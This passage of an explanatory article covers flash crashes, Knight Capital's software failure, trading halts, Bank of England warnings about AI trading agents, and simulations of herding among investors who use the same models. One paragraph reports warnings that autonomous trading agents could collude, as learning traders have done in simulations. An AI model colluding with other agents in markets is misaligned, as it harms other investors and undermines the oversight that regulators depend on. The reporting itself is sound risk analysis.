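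In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. Sarao's orders had made up a fifth or more of the sell orders visible in the E-Mini market on the day of the 2010 crash, but his spoofing program had stopped running by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Grundfest, by then a law professor, and two colleagues concluded that the spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data fitted the regulators' explanation.

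Ananth Madhavan, an economist at the fund manager BlackRock, found that shares whose trading was spread over more exchanges fell further. That helps explain the second collapse but not the first, because the E-Mini traded on only one exchange. The large sale, the thin market and the fast traders' reselling together explain the timing better than any one of them does alone.

### Knight Capital's faulty software

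On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and the eighth server still had the code for that function. The old code was meant to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when the order was complete. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, so the server kept sending orders.

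Only 212 customer orders passed through that server, but it made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the fault removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way.

A programming error caused Knight's loss, which would have happened even if every other firm's software had been perfect. The 2010 fund's program followed its owner's instructions exactly. The two cases need different remedies because a firm can test its own code before using it but cannot test how every other firm's code will respond.

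### What the safeguards can do

Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to check each order before it reaches an exchange and block those that exceed limits on price, size or the firm's total commitments. Knight could see its losses growing but had not linked its limits to anything that would stop the orders. A working limit would have capped Knight's loss, but it would have done little in 2010, because the fund could pay for its trades and each of its orders was small.

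Limits on single shares deal with the second collapse of 2010. A trial that June paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Since 2013, a large company's shares have usually been unable to trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses. The SEC also banned stub quotes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports doubts in the industry that regulators could prevent another crash without holding back innovation.

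Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds could not do so while some of those shares were paused, and the prices of a few funds briefly fell far below the value of their holdings.

A halt may also hasten the fall it is meant to stop, because investors who fear being unable to sell will sell sooner. The quick fall to the second threshold in October 1997 fits this theory, and Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders hurried their orders as the closure approached. A more striking case is China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and a closure for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. On 7 January the market fell to the second threshold about two minutes after trading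 resumed from the first halt. The authorities dropped the rule the next day.

These cases are hard to interpret because prices near a threshold are already falling fast and might have kept falling without the threshold. US markets now halt for 15 minutes after falls of 7 and 13 per cent and close after a fall of 20 per cent. In March 2020 they reached the first threshold on four days but never reached the second. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant sign that the thresholds had sped up selling. China's thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, so traders who had just been shut out had good reason to expect another halt within minutes. The evidence suggests that halts are more likely to speed up selling when thresholds are low or close together.

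### The Bank of England's warnings

Regulators now ask whether AI agents could recreate these conditions. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed two ways AI could threaten financial stability in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons).

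The Bank of England's tone became more urgent in 2026. In April it rejected lawmakers' criticism that its approach was "wait-and-see" and said it was running simulations of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents could make prices swing more in a crisis if they respond alike to the same triggers. She raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty models and said the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

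Hall returned to the subject on 11 November. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports the warning that autonomous agents could also collude, as learning traders have in simulations, and might threaten markets' supply of buyers and sellers. Later that month, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee examined what might happen when agents at different institutions act on similar information.

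These are warnings about the future. Breeden acknowledged that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly. In St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Even if they are right about professional trading, millions of small investors could start using AI agents sooner.

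### Simulations of investors who share a model

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated that possibility. Each investor's AI agent forms a view of 20 shares, adjusts the portfolio and applies automatic risk rules. Kohli first calculated how many independent opinions such a market contains. If there are very many investors, the number is

$$\frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\rho + (1-\rho)H]}.$$

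Here $h$ is the part of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances, $\rho$ is the part of the rest that all AI models share, and $H$ measures how concentrated the market for models is. Kohli set $h$ at 0.4, $\rho$ at 0.48 and $H$ at 0.66, basing $H$ on one company's 80.5 per cent share of chatbot use in September 2026. The result is about 2.0, so millions of investors hold only as many independent opinions as two people would. Even if the market were split among very many providers, the number would rise only to 3.5.

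In the simulation, however, relying on the same few models did not increase market-wide selling. The agents' shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The big falls came from the automatic risk rules. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30 per cent halved theirs after losing 15 per cent. These rules closely resemble portfolio insurance. When agents applied them every day and traded at once, the worst five-day falls the rules caused were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

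Spreading clients among more AI providers made almost no difference to those falls. Giving clients different thresholds, spreading each sale over several days and limiting the agents' share of trading together reduced them by 63 per cent. More providers did help when one model was faulty. A false pessimistic signal lowered the market by about 1.05 per cent if it reached only the dominant provider's clients, but by 0.19 per cent if it reached only the clients of one of ten equal providers.

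Kohli also replayed past crashes with AI agents holding a tenth of the market. In the 2020 crash, the agents added about 8.6 percentage points to a fall of 39.7 per cent. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early, began buying before the bottom and left the final low slightly higher. All of these figures depend on how many agents Kohli assumed would follow the risk rules, and nobody has measured how many real ones do.

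Other simulations give more reason to doubt that investors act independently when they use models from different providers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies acted more alike than two weak models from the same company. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) fed language models' measured decisions into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for similar behaviour to cause a crash. It also tested the controls that market rules require and found that none of the academic trading systems it assessed included them.
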